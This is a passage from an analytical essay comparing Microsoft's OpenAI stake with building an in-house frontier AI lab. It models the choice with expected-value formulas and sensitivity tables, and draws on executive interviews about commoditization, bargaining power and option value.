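| **Models are hard to copy** | The lab and the asset owner have to bargain, so a stake is useful | The lab keeps most of the profit, so it pays to own one |

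Nadella has argued that models will be easy to copy. He told Dwarkesh Patel that model companies may suffer a "winner's curse", doing the hard work while somebody else gets the reward. A lab can make an extraordinary advance, he said, but "it's one copy away from that being commoditized", and a company with good data and software could then take an openly available model and train it further. In an earlier interview with Patel, he said Microsoft had learned from the web that spotting a technology is not enough, since it had expected the web to matter but not that search would become the most profitable part.

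Dylan Patel replied that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025, although there were more open Chinese models than ever and several strong American rivals. This is a serious problem for Nadella's argument, because if customers could easily use a copy, Anthropic should have had to cut its prices. But computing capacity was scarce at the time, which tends to keep prices up, so the margins may not last.

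Microsoft's sales network helped it sell Copilot to companies that already had Office, but OpenAI found hundreds of millions of users for ChatGPT without that network. A stake is useful when nobody knows whether labs or distributors will keep the profit, because Microsoft would gain through its OpenAI shares in the first case and through its own products in the second.

Teece also warned that a company that buys a critical capability from another firm may create a stronger competitor. He recommended owning such assets, or taking a minority position if cash was short. Microsoft had plenty of cash in 2019 but lacked experienced people and time, and a minority position can be just as sensible for a company short of those.

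### A numerical comparison

The choice can be reduced to two formulas:

value of a stake = *p* × *s* × *V* + *A* − *c* − *H*

value of building = *q* × *V* − *C*

*V* is what a successful lab is worth, *p* is the partner's chance of success and *s* is the size of the stake. *A* is the value of access to the partner's models, *c* is the price of the stake and *H* is the loss from hold-up. For an in-house lab, *q* is the chance of success and *C* is the cost.

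Suppose a successful lab is worth $850 billion, close to OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. A 27% stake in a lab with a 50% chance of success costs $12 billion. Building a lab costs $100 billion, which is less than five quarters of OpenAI's spending at its recent rate. Leaving out access and hold-up, the stake's expected net value is 0.5 × 0.27 × $850 billion − $12 billion, or about $103 billion. The stake beats building if building's chance of success is below about 24%, where its expected net value is 0.24 × $850 billion − $100 billion, or about $104 billion.

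The next table halves and doubles each assumption in turn. A lower break-even chance is better for building.

| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even chance if halved | Break-even chance if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful lab | $850 billion | 34% | 19% |
| Size of the stake | 27% | 17% | 37% |
| Partner's chance of success | 50% | 17% | 37% |
| Price of the stake | $12 billion | 25% | 22% |
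| Cost of building | $100 billion | 18% | 36% |

The price of the stake hardly affects whether it beats building, and the answer would be the same if Microsoft had paid twice as much. The more a successful frontier model would be worth, the stronger the case for building, because the builder keeps all of that value.

Whether a stake beats building depends most on the company's own chance of success. Each percentage point of that chance adds $8.5 billion to the expected value of building, whereas each point of the partner's chance adds only $2.3 billion to the expected value of a 27% stake. Building loses $15 billion on average if the company has a 10% chance, but gains $325 billion, about three times as much as the stake, if it has a 50% chance.

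Microsoft's chance of success is also the hardest number to estimate. In 2019 Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind, which suggests a low chance. But Microsoft was rich and had a respected research division, and 24% is a low threshold. MAI's recent progress does not settle the question, because that team started later, with better chips, published methods and access to OpenAI's technology. In 2019 someone could reasonably have put Microsoft's chance above or below 24%.

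Access and hold-up could also change the result. A successful in-house lab would supply Microsoft's products too, so *A* should include only the extra benefit of the stake, such as getting good models years sooner. The break-even chance would rise to about 30% if that benefit exceeded the hold-up losses by $50 billion, and fall to 18% if the losses exceeded the benefit by the same amount.

### How far to trust the numbers

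The calculation uses a value that nobody knew in 2019. Microsoft's original contract also capped its profits. Even if Microsoft had been entitled to the full amount that the earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion, the stake would have been worth only $38 billion, and the break-even chance would have been 16%. Much of the stake's advantage therefore comes from the October 2025 restructuring, which removed the cap.

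A successful in-house lab might also have been worth less than OpenAI, because much of OpenAI's value comes from consumers who use ChatGPT, and Microsoft struggled to attract consumers. If a successful lab would have been worth half as much as OpenAI, building would have needed a 48% chance of success to match the stake.

The option argument also favours a cautious builder, because Microsoft could have stopped an in-house programme that was going badly. If it spent $30 billion first and the other $70 billion only on a lab that was going to succeed, the break-even chance of success would fall from 24% to 17%.

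The model also leaves out datacentres, on which Microsoft has spent far more than on its OpenAI stake. If both routes need the same buildings and chips, the omission doesn't affect the comparison. But Microsoft is building datacentres partly to supply OpenAI, and would have to find other customers if OpenAI faltered. An expected loss of $50 billion on that capacity would lower the break-even chance to 18%. Profits from renting the capacity to OpenAI would raise the break-even chance, and a failed in-house lab would also leave machines idle.

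The model's most serious fault is that it treats taking a stake and building as alternatives. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all done both, as the FTC noted. Taking a stake first can also make building cheaper later.

Suppose the 24% chance that Microsoft's lab succeeds combines a 50% chance that frontier AI proves valuable, in which case OpenAI succeeds, with a 48% chance that Microsoft's lab then succeeds too. If Microsoft waits to find out whether AI is valuable before building, it saves $100 billion if it isn't. But a late lab may be worth only half as much, or $425 billion.

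| Route | Average value |
|---|---|
| Stake alone | $103 billion |
| Build at once | $104 billion |
| Wait without a stake, then build | $52 billion |
| Take the stake, then build | $155 billion |
| Take the stake, then build at half the cost | $180 billion |

Waiting without a stake is the worst choice here, because the company arrives late and owns nothing while it waits. Taking the stake first and building later is better than doing either alone. These figures leave out any loss in OpenAI's value caused by a second lab, which slightly favors the combined route, but the gap is wide enough that this route would still be best after some loss.

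The last row assumes that the licence halves the cost of building, and some evidence suggests that it helps. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft avoids distillation while developing its own models, but gets some performance gains at the end by distilling from OpenAI's technology. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's chip and system designs except those for consumer hardware. Nobody has published how much money the licence saves.

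### The case for building early

A company that waits to build its own models may be unable to catch up. In 2025, Dylan Patel told Nadella that Microsoft was saving money by not duplicating OpenAI's work, but that its access would end in seven years. He asked how anyone could be confident that Microsoft would then reach the top five just by spending more. Good researchers are scarce, and other labs were already paying heavily for them.

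Nadella answered by naming people Microsoft had hired from Google's Gemini team and DeepMind. The hires showed that Microsoft could recruit, but not that a new team could quickly match one that had worked together for years.

Dixit and Pindyck observe that companies in other industries often keep a loss-making plant open because closing it would scatter the workers' skills, which would be expensive to reassemble. By the same logic, a company that licenses a partner's models should keep a capable research team even if it seems redundant. Microsoft let its own researchers go short of computing power after 2019, and five years later it hired a new team from Inflection. When Thompson asked Nadella whether relying on OpenAI had "lulled" Microsoft to sleep, Nadella did not really answer, saying instead that competition had increased and that he was glad Microsoft had taken its chance with OpenAI.

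An in-house model also gives a company more bargaining power, even if the model is second best. Suppose a partner's model is worth $10 to Microsoft for a task, and Microsoft's own model is worth $7 and costs the same to run. The partner can charge Microsoft at most $3 to use its model. If Microsoft had no model of its own and no other supplier, the partner could charge up to $10. This will matter most when Microsoft negotiates for access after 2032.

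Building its own models gives Microsoft more control. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wants a line of models "which we control end-to-end", and that customers can adapt MAI models far more deeply than other companies' models. Microsoft cannot offer that customisation if it needs a supplier's permission. Owning the model also saves the margin that an outside supplier would charge.

Dwarkesh Patel made the most ambitious argument for owning a leading model. People become valuable by learning on the job, and he expects AI models to do the same. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so the leading lab's advantage would keep growing. For a company without the leading model, other models would be a poor substitute because they would have learned much less.

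Nadella conceded that if one model were the most widely used everywhere and learned from all the data, the contest would be over. He thinks this is unlikely, since different models lead in different industries and countries, as different databases do. If Dwarkesh Patel is right and one lab does win, owning a quarter of it would be worth a great deal, but Microsoft's software business could still suffer badly.

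### The case for the stake

A stake lets a company learn from an expensive research programme while other investors pay for most of it. In one 2026 round, other investors agreed to provide OpenAI with about ten times what Microsoft had paid over seven years. By June, their investment had reduced Microsoft's percentage stake only slightly. They would have been much less willing to finance a research department inside Microsoft.

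Nadella's main argument in 2025 was that Microsoft should not waste scarce computing power repeating OpenAI's work. He preferred to improve OpenAI's models for particular jobs. For Excel, Microsoft adapted a GPT model to work directly with formulas, rather than only from what appears on the screen, so that it could find and correct its own mistakes. Microsoft could use its own computing power for things OpenAI did not provide, such as cheaper image and voice models for Copilot.

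The stake also limits the loss if the research fails. In the example, the investor can lose $12 billion on the shares, or about one month of Microsoft's operating profit at its fiscal 2026 rate. The builder can lose $100 billion, or nearly eight months' profit. The limit does not apply to any datacentres that the investor builds for the lab.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, regards the shares as a secondary benefit. When Thompson asked how he weighed his roles as operator and investor, Nadella said that Microsoft is an operating company and "investment is just more of an accident". He compared OpenAI to the German software company SAP, which helped make Microsoft's SQL Server database a success while prospering itself. On that view, the most valuable part of the deal is access to OpenAI's technology, which a company could also get from a licence without owning shares. But in 2019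 OpenAI needed capital more than it needed customers, and Microsoft got the licence by providing that capital.
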